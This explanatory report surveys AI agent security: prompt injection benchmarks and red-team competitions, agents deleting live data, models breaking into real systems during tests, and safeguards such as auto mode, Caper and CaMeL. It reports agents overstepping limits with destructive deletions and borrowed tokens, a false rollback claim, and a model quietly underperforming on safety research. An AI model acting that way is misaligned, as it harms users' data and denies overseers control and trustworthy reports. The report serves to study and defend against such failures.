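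The separate scores showed that more capable models were often easier to attack in 2024, which a single score would have hidden. Weak models sometimes tried to follow the planted instruction but failed, which made them look secure. Attacks also did damage when they didn't achieve the attacker's goal, since most models' task completion rates fell by 10 to 25 percentage points under attack.

Attack success rates varied widely by setting. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of the Slack tests, where the attacker controlled much of what the agent read. They never succeeded at one travel goal, which required the agent to both book an expensive hotel and leak personal information.

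These results are now mainly of historical interest, because by late 2025 leading models resisted nearly all of the fixed attacks in such benchmarks. Real attackers change their approach when it fails, so researchers needed tests in which the attacker could also adapt.

### Paying people to attack agents

Public competitions solve part of this problem by offering prizes for new attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 scenarios. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

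Every type of attack succeeded at least once against every model. Indirect attacks worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. The gap was widest when the attacker wanted the agent to take a forbidden action (36.8% compared with 4.2%). This is a particular problem for agents because indirect attacks arrive through outside material, and reading such material is most of what agents do.

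Dziemian and colleagues report on a later competition, which tested only indirect attacks. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents that call tools, 3.1% against agents that operate a screen and mouse, and 2.5% against coding agents.

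These success rates understate how often agents took harmful actions, because most of the attacks counted as successful only if the agent also hid what it had done. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 hid its harmful actions about a quarter of the time, so its 0.5% attack success rate implies that it took a harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts.

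In other ways, the rates are too high. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A criminal would usually have to guess both. Most models also ran with extended reasoning off, to make the comparison fair to models without it. One model tested both ways resisted attacks slightly better with reasoning on.

Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the paper, and their employers' models were among those tested. The competition hid the models' names from participants, which makes it harder for anyone's preferences to affect the ranking.

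### One attempt or a thousand

A success rate of 0.5% sounds low, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and doesn't affect the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For the best and worst models in the competition, that gives:

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
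|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 8.5% | 8.5% | 59% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Real attempts don't follow this formula exactly. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios. If they had spread these attempts evenly, and each had the same 0.5% chance of success, about 30 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 13 did. Participants chose where to spend their effort, which explains some of the difference, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others. Which tasks are vulnerable may matter more to an agent's owner than the average success rate.

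Zou and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by replaying 4,700 of the best attacks from their competition. Models failed in 20% to 60% of the scenarios after one attempt, and most models failed in nearly all of them after ten. These rates are much higher than in the competition because every replayed attack had already worked on some model.

Attackers can also try an attack once on many people. If it works on 0.5% of assistants, emailing it to 10,000 people who use one would compromise about 50 assistants. The risk to each person is small, but that doesn't matter to an attacker who has no particular target.

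### The latest results

The newest models look close to secure against attacks from the competitions. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that these attacks succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection.

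Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the problem isn't solved despite these numbers, because more capable attackers still get through. In November 2026 they published a test in which attacking AI agents could make up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. A scenario counted as resisted only if every attempt failed.

| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted after 150 attempts | After all 320 |
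|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The last three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They do well on tests of general ability, so a company that chooses a model by those tests could easily end up with an agent that is very easy to hijack.

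The results also depended on the attacker. The table shows attacks by Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker in the test. When any of the three weaker Gemini models attacked, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios for 150 attempts. Anyone who can use a better model can mount stronger attacks, so a model's resistance this year may not predict how well it will resist next year's attackers.

Attacks on Gemini 4 Argon eventually succeeded in 34% of scenarios, but this isn't an estimate of how often criminals would succeed. The attacking agents learned from each failure, which a criminal often can't do, and Google turned off the defences that normally surround its models. In a smaller test with those defences on and a different attacker, attacks on Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in six of 80 AgentDojo cases, with up to 25 attempts per case.

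The attacker's goals were harmless too. In one scenario, the attacker tried to make an assistant that was booking a tutoring session record somebody's blood pressure instead. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to test whether a model sticks to its user's request, not whether it recognises a crime. A model that has fallen for an injection might still refuse to send passwords to a stranger. An attacker could also build a harmful result out of steps that each look innocent.

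More realistic figures may come soon. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says Gray Swan has repeated its indirect injection competition several times, most recently in August 2026, and is now running a three-week contest against complete agent products. Reflection, an AI developer, is one of the sponsors and has entered its own model.

### Can anyone fix it completely?

The NCSC's David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection. He advises organisations to assume that an attacker will sometimes control the agent, and to consider the worst that attacker could do with direct access to its tools. If an organisation can't accept that outcome, the job may not suit a language model. He fears a repeat of the break-ins that websites suffered through SQL injection for about a decade before better practices spread.

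OpenAI agrees that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams, but it is more optimistic about living with the problem. It expects to find new attacks before criminals do and retrain its agents against them, until people can trust an agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. Because OpenAI sells the agent in question, it has little commercial reason to say that the problem will last, so that admission is fairly credible, while its optimism deserves more caution.

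An attacker who finds one good method of deceiving an agent can reuse it on a scale that has no real equivalent in deceiving people. Companies employ people even though they fall for fraudulent emails, so comparing an agent to a colleague is reasonable up to a point. But two employees rarely make exactly the same mistake, whereas millions of people may use copies of the same model. Weaknesses also carry over between models. Dziemian and colleagues found one group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on nine models. The attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest target, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

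Some vendors sell filters that they say catch 95% of attacks. Willison replies that 95% is a failing grade in web security, where attackers keep trying. Kurakin and colleagues likewise conclude that training the model is probably not enough by itself.

### When the user is the attacker

Some attackers use agents themselves instead of hijacking other people's. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. The group had lied to the model about why it wanted the work done. The agent exaggerated its results and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its output.

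Permission prompts don't help against a malicious user, so either the model has to refuse or the company that runs it has to notice. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.1 refuses malicious requests to coding and computer-use agents about as often as its other recent models, while still helping with legitimate security work. Malicious and legitimate requests can look identical, because a company testing its own defences and a spy testing someone else's both start by looking for a way in.

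## What goes wrong when no attacker is involved?

An agent can do serious damage even when its user is honest and no attacker is involved. In the best-documented cases, agents deleted data because they were wrong about what they were deleting and had more access than their tasks required. Most of the evidence comes from the people who lost the data or the companies that supplied the tools. Neither is a neutral source, and they disagree on some important details.

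### A code freeze that existed only in the chat

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app for SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He used an agent from Replit, which lets people create software by describing what they want. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles.

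Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. By SaaStr's count, he gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, but it kept making changes. Then some database queries came back empty, and SaaStr says the agent "panicked" and ran destructive commands. SaaStr doesn't explain why, but the agent may have concluded that the database was broken and needed repair.

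The commands reached real records because Replit used a single database for development and live data. Lemkin hadn't realised this. Replit also had no way to enforce a freeze, so the agent could still make changes despite his order.

Afterwards, the agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier state, wouldn't work. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025). Ignorance explains the agent's claim at least as well as SaaStr's view that it was a lie, because SaaStr also says the agent couldn't read Replit's documentation on backups. That documentation, quoted in The Stack, describes a rollback that covers database changes, so anyone who looked it up would have had good reason to doubt the agent.

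Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company then separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr remains the only source for the number of warnings and the claim of concealment.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS, founded by Jer Crane, makes software that car rental companies use to run their bookings. It lost its live database on Friday 24 April 2026. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, it happened like this:

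1. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. It ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data.
3. To do so it needed a token, a kind of password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses.
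4. It sent Railway a single delete command. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the live database. This took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible account from the record available to it. Still, such a guess fits the command, which identified the volume by a string of letters and digits that doesn't show whether the data is live.

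The two companies disagree about whether customers could restrict the token's access. Crane says they couldn't, because every Railway token has full power over an account. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab doesn't name the customer but quotes the same command. Abdelwahab says customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, and this token had the broadest access possible, but concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious.

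They agree on the most important fact, that the agent found a stored token with access to the whole account. A narrower token might still have let the agent delete the database, because none of the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists is limited to one kind of operation. For example, a token for managing the live project's web addresses might also have been able to delete its data.

Crane published his account more than 30 hours after the deletion, when his only backup was three months old. Renters were arriving to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the data, which Crane confirmed on 27 April in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware.

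Railway could recover the data because it had more copies than its customer could see. Crane says the ordinary backups were stored on the same volume and were deleted with it. Abdelwahab says the deletion made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, whether or not a customer sets up backups. He doesn't specify which copy Railway restored.

Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Deletions through the API, which programs use, took effect immediately with no way to undo them, until Railway changed this after the incident. No one could have told from the action alone whether it was reversible, which is one reason to treat Anthropic's figure of 0.8% for irreversible actions as approximate.

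### Claude Code and the links it took for folders

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The whole story rests on this developer's account. The post has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Antipov (2026) gives the most detailed account in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* and notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

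InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) describes a developer who used an AI agent to repair software that analyses historical data on stock options. The agent had instructions to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", the copy of the project used for testing. An existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first.

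The old mirror contained 614 junctions, which in Windows look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. These led to the live project. The script treated them as part of the mirror and deleted the files it found there. According to its log, it deleted 55,550 files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the mirror.

The script could do this because nothing confined it to the mirror. Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, an add-on that runs Linux inside Windows.

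The developer couldn't recover the files from the local version history because the script had damaged that too. Git, the standard system for recording changes to code, keeps its records in a folder inside the project. Git could still list thousands of file names, but the stored contents were gone, and the developer had no current copy in a remote repository.

Unlike Replit's agent, this one reported the damage at once and told the developer to stop and read its message, but the script had already finished. Other developers on Reddit criticised the lack of a remote copy, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The criticism is fair, but a backup would only have limited the loss, because the agent would still have deleted files it had been told to leave alone.

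### A television season that an agent probably didn't delete

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that the production company Mastiff had "let an AI agent into the server", and that the agent had deleted the whole edited second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) repeated the newspaper's claim that hundreds of days of work were gone, but described the AI's role as disputed.

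The broadcaster, TV4, denied that AI was involved. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that TV4 investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup, as does Prada (2026) in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*. The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again, but the premiere has moved from November to 2027.

TV4 has a stake in how a failure on its own programme is explained, but its account rests on an investigation, while the claim that an agent was involved comes from an initial newspaper report. Unless better evidence appears, there is no agent's instruction or wrong inference to reconstruct. If TV4 is right, a person made much the same mistake as the agents at PocketOS and Replit, and the person's employer fared worse with its backup.

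### The right action on the wrong target

OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux says this happened most often when users gave Codex full access without a sandbox or the automatic reviewer. The model tried to set up a temporary folder by changing HOME, the setting programs use to find the user's own files. It then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

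This makes four cases in which an agent probably did delete something important:

| Agent | Likely mistake | What let it act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Treated empty query results as a fault to repair | One database for development and live data | Owner recovered the data |
| Cursor at PocketOS | Took a live volume for a test volume | A stored token for the whole account | Railway recovered the data |
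| Claude Code | Took links to live files for copies | Unrestricted access to the developer's files | Developer had no current copy |
| Codex | Took the home folder for a temporary one | Full access without a sandbox | Sottiaux's statement doesn't cover recovery |

In these incidents, except perhaps at Replit, the agent was wrong about what a name pointed to. Deleting an old test copy is routine, and the command looks the same whether the folder holds a copy or the only original. Even an attentive user might therefore have approved the deletion at a permission prompt. To catch the error in a cleanup script, the user would have had to notice the junctions that the agent missed. A prompt would have been more likely to work at PocketOS, where Crane might well have asked why a mismatched credential required deleting storage.

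Written instructions didn't prevent the damage either. Lemkin had ordered a freeze, the Claude Code user had told the agent to leave the originals alone, and Crane says the PocketOS agent had rules against unrequested destructive commands. Crane also cites a Cursor user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" in December 2025. The agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands. Crane concludes that rules in a prompt are only advice, and that the systems an agent acts on have to enforce them.

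The evidence supports him, and the Claude Code case adds another reason. An instruction to protect certain files is little use if the agent doesn't recognise them. The Claude Code agent may have been trying to obey, since it set out to delete only the mirror.

Abdelwahab argues that a person who makes a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. This may be true of some agents, but the one that deleted the 48,218 files stopped and reported it. Railway also has an interest in emphasizing the agent's role. In these cases, the outcome depended more on whether there was a copy the agent couldn't access than on what the agent did after its mistake, which is why backups and restricted credentials are important remedies.

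### When a model takes the real world for a test

AI developers test how well their models can hack by having them attack simulated computer networks. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during such tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where other people could have downloaded it.

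People caused the first error, but in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had behaved in a misaligned way, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The PocketOS agent made a similar mistake on a smaller scale when it assumed its command would affect only staging.

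Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything in the four incidents, which don't include a separate one reported by British government testers. The company was investigating its own models, so its admission of recklessness is more convincing than its finding that they hid nothing. Meta also confirmed a break-in during testing, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and Google confirmed that Gemini had entered real companies' systems, according to The Indian Express (September 2026).

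Newer models seem better at staying within limits. Anthropic ran several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it, much as the PocketOS agent used a token it found. Mythos 5 used them in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

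The drop from 39% is large, but the difference between the two lowest figures is too small to matter. These rates don't apply to everyday work, because Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and most tasks offer no such opening. But 3.1% isn't negligible for an agent that often finds one, since it would go outside its limits about 31 times in a thousand situations like those in the test.

The low figure for Mythos 5.2 may also be partly an effect of testing. The model was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

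A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real work, which would make the 3.1% figure too low. The break-ins show that a model too ready to believe it is in a simulation may also do real harm, because it thinks nothing is at stake. Sandbox tests can't measure the size of either effect, since researchers would need to know what the model does when it is confident that the situation is real.

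### Worse work without a warning

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a failure that is harder to notice than deleted files. OpenAI's staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during AI safety research. The model did not tell them that it was doing worse work.

To measure this, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and others as research on making models more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on the safety tasks and about 16% on the capabilities tasks. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap between the two.

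The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI says that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. After a refusal, the researchers would have known to find another way to get the work done, whereas a quiet failure could lead them to conclude that a promising idea doesn't work. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, but OpenAI hasn't found the exact cause.

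OpenAI's automatic monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and a user would have even less chance of spotting it. The model failed most of the tasks under either framing because they were hard, so a single failure looks like ordinary difficulty. OpenAI could see the gap between framings because it compared many matched tasks, but a user usually delegates a job once and has nothing to compare the result with.

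This finding weakens the common assumption that an agent that reports an obstacle has really met one. Lemkin's agent also gave a believable technical reason for giving up when it said a rollback was impossible. The finding doesn't suggest that the agent fixing the web shop's discount bug is secretly holding back, because the test covered one model and one sensitive kind of work, and a checkout page is unlikely to raise ethical doubts. Whether an agent is ignorant or evasive matters a great deal to the company that trains it, but in both cases the user needs to check the claim against something the agent didn't write.

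### Why nobody can turn incidents into a rate

Incident reports can't show how often agents destroy data, because they cover only the failures. Calculating a rate also requires a denominator, such as the number of tasks agents carried out. Suppose the press reported 20 serious deletions last year and 60 this year. If people gave agents five times as many tasks this year, the reported rate per task fell by 40%, even though the number of reported deletions tripled.

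The number of reported failures is unreliable too. A company that restores its data before customers notice has little reason to tell anyone. Crane, who had contacted lawyers, went public while his customers were in trouble and listed earlier Cursor failures that he said showed a pattern. The cases may all be genuine, but someone in a dispute with a vendor has no reason to look for sessions where nothing went wrong.

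Errors also occur in the other direction, as they probably did with the television season. In a thread on OpenAI's forum called *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, users report vanished files. One says that everything in a friend's Documents folder disappeared on the day they first used Codex, although full access was off. If Codex was responsible, the problem extends beyond the settings Sottiaux described. But another person complains of something that "infected everything", which sounds more like malware than an agent's mistake.

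Public databases have the same problems. The AI Incident Database, whose *SaaStr* page covers the Replit case, accepts reports from the public, so its contents depend on what people notice and choose to submit. The OECD's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. Anyone adding up such entries would count the loss as permanent unless they checked the companies' own statements.

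Security vendors publish many of the available incident counts, and they have a commercial interest in making the problem look large. Their customers may also have had more incidents than most companies, since a company that has just had one has more reason to buy protection.

The companies that run agents can best estimate how often these failures happen. OpenAI knows how many Codex sessions it serves, so it could report what share led to complaints about deleted files, instead of only "a handful of reports". It could also search a random sample of sessions for deletions outside the project folder, which would catch some losses that users never reported. Outside researchers would need access to the same records to check the results.

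## Which safeguards reduce the risk without losing the time saved?

Limiting what an agent can reach and making its mistakes reversible seem to prevent the most harm for the time they take. These safeguards require effort to set up but add little time per task, and they work even when nobody is paying attention. Having a person approve every step takes the most time, and reviewers catch surprisingly little. Automated approval is quick and probably better than a tired human, but its measured miss rate depends heavily on the test.

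| Safeguard | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step approval | Actions that look wrong to a careful reader | Harm that the prompt doesn't show, and anything a tired user approves | A person's attention throughout the task |
| Plan approval | A wrong goal or approach, before work starts | Departures from the plan, and harm inside a routine step | Usually a few minutes per task |
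| Restricted credentials | Anything the credential doesn't allow | Misuse of the access that remains | Setup, and tasks that fail for lack of a permission |
| Sandbox | Damage outside its limits | Damage inside them, and leaks through any open network connection | Setup and upkeep |
| Backups and undo | Permanent loss of data | Leaks, payments and sent messages | Storage, and time to restore |
| Automated approval | Many actions that look dangerous | Harm that the command's text doesn't reveal | Seconds per check, and some blocked safe actions |

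### Limiting what the agent can reach

In the deletion incidents, agents had more access than their tasks required. An agent fixing the web shop's discount bug needs to edit the shop's code, but it doesn't need the password to the live order database. Without the password, it can't delete the orders, even if a planted bug report or its own wrong guess leads it to try.

It is hard to know in advance which permissions an agent will need for a task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested models that choose an agent's permissions for each task. One of them, based on RoBERTa-large, removed at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and Claude Haiku did so in 11%. Those tasks would fail unless someone restored the permission. A developer who sets permissions by hand may make fewer mistakes, but this takes time.

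A sandbox restricts the agent's whole working environment. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Claude Code's sandbox isolates commands from the network and the rest of the file system, and lets the agent write only to the folder where it started and its subfolders. This also means fewer permission prompts, so a sandbox can save time as well as limit damage.

Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. The article promotes an alternative, but the complaint is fair, since an agent that downloads software packages and calls a payment company's test system needs an exception for each.

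Backups help when the other safeguards fail, as long as the agent can't delete them too. They can restore the web shop's orders, but they don't help once a customer list has leaked.

### Approving the plan

Users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, which suggests that they give plans more thought. One approval per task also takes much less time than dozens. But a plan that includes "run the database migration" doesn't show what the migration script deletes.

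Even plan approval may be unnecessary for routine work. The research system *Hedwig* uses a user's earlier decisions to learn when to ask for approval. For a simulated user who had approved 95% of requests, it stopped asking about low-risk plans but still asked about those involving security-sensitive files. This division seems sensible, although a simulated user can't show whether real people would be comfortable with it.

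### How auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode uses a second AI model, instead of the user, to decide whether to approve actions. Users had been accepting 93% of permission prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of active users of the terminal version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Auto mode therefore often replaces a check that was already weak.

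The agent can read and search files without going through the new check. It can also edit files inside the project without it, because developers can review and reverse those edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow each one. A fast first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass re-examines whatever the first one flagged.

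The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to influence its decisions. It also doesn't receive the contents of files and web pages, so text an attacker plants there doesn't reach it. A separate filter scans those contents and warns the agent about likely prompt injections.

The default rules block actions that destroy data or send it outside, weaken security, rely on untrusted code or services, or bypass review and affect other people's work. The user's request matters too. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" may mean only the copies on their own machine, so the classifier should block the deletion of shared ones. The agent then receives the reason for the block and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step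 in.

Anthropic published these error rates for the original version:

| Test | Type of error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from its own staff's sessions | Blocked a safe action | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions in which an agent overstepped | Allowed a dangerous action | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Allowed a dangerous action | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. The first pass alone would have missed only 6.6% of these actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones, or about one in 12. Anthropic accepted more misses so that users would be interrupted far less often.

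### Is it better than a person?

To compare auto mode with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. Partway through each coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

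The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding a person like them to auto mode would have helped very little.

But the testers worked in an environment made for the study, where none of their own work was at risk. They may have read prompts less carefully than someone working on their employer's live database. The test is good evidence that auto mode beats inattentive approval, but weak evidence that it beats careful approval.

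Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't measure how often either mode leads to harm in general.

Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers produce about 25% more pull requests. Users who chose auto mode may already have been delegating more work, so it's unclear how much of the difference auto mode caused.

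Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report the least favourable result in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. In April, they gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as to cancel "my stale job" on a system with similar jobs belonging to other people. The agent attempted 142 unsafe actions, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81%), including 51 file edits that the classifier never checks. The classifier allowed 70% of the unsafe actions it did check and blocked 32% of the safe ones.

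Ji and colleagues caution that their 81% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they chose cases in which permitted and forbidden targets were easy to confuse. Their simulated systems also kept live records in project files, which made file edits unusually dangerous. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about its surroundings, so it may do better now. Still, most of the deletion incidents involved mistaking a forbidden target for a permitted one.

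### Has auto mode solved prompt injection?

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test auto mode against prompt injection. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic reviewer was 5.83%.

The result is weak evidence about auto mode itself, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. Their average attack success rate with all permission checks off was 0.09%, and at that rate 720 attempts would produce less than one success on average. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a real attacker could adapt to the current product. The 72 scenarios are too few to rule out a weakness that appears in a few per cent of similar scenarios. The comparison with Codex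 may be out of date, since OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

A separate test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, did try to find attacks that beat the classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement also held on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

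Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that it would not have prevented 11% of the harmful actions in the tester study. He wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results, and doubts that any version could catch a malicious software package whose instructions look like ordinary setup steps. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Later that month, Willison (2026) reported that security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that Rehberger says works 80% of the time.

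### Trying a command before approving it

A command's text may not reveal what it does. A developer's usual cleanup command might delete only old build files in one project but source code in another, depending on the script it runs. A classifier that reads only the command can't tell the two cases apart.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested a system called Caper that runs each command in a sandbox and records what changed. Caper then gives a short report to a model that decides whether to approve the changes. If the model approves, Caper keeps them; otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why they were rejected.

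They compared Caper with other safeguards on 682 general coding tasks and on 102 tasks in which a normal-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file:

| Safeguard | General tasks ending in harm | General tasks completed safely | Hidden-damage tasks ending in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% |
| Rule-based checker | 15.0% | 47.9% | 69.6% |
| Three general safety models | 16.0% to 18.8% | 44.7% to 53.1% | 62.7% to 94.1% |
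| Agent reviews and undoes its own changes | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% |

Every safeguard in the table reduced the share of general tasks that the agent completed safely. Undo worked poorly on hidden damage because it depended on the agent noticing a problem. In 36 of the 102 tasks, the agent never reversed anything, and 33 of those ended in harm.

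The figures for auto mode need some caution because its classifier ran on an OpenAI model here, and the test inside Claude Code used a different setup from most of the others. In a fairer comparison, Caper replaced the built-in classifier in Claude Code, with the same models. Harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on general tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-damage tasks.

The researchers built both Caper and the hidden-damage test, so an independent test would be valuable. Still, the approach looks promising because it adds so little time. A typical approval took about three seconds, plus half a second for the sandbox. When the researchers replaced the damaging tools with harmless ones, Caper wrongly blocked only 1% of the tasks.

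Caper can undo only changes made inside its sandbox, so the trial must run without real network access. A malicious program could also behave well during the trial and cause damage later, a case that neither set of tasks tested.

### Separating instructions from data

The approvers so far all rely on a model to recognise a bad action. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and other researchers introduced in 2025, instead limits what untrusted text can influence. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to divide the agent's work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains the design, which would handle a request to summarise unread emails roughly like this:

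1. A planning model reads the user's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, has them summarised and shows the user the result.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. A second model reads the emails and returns a summary. It has no tools.
4. The software labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it, and can check those labels before any tool call.

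If one email contains a hidden request to forward the user's tax documents, the agent can't carry it out, because the program has no step that sends email and the second model can't add one. The attacker could still put a false statement in the summary. If the user had asked the agent to send a document to an address in one of the emails, the attacker might also try to change the address. The labels are meant to catch changes like this.

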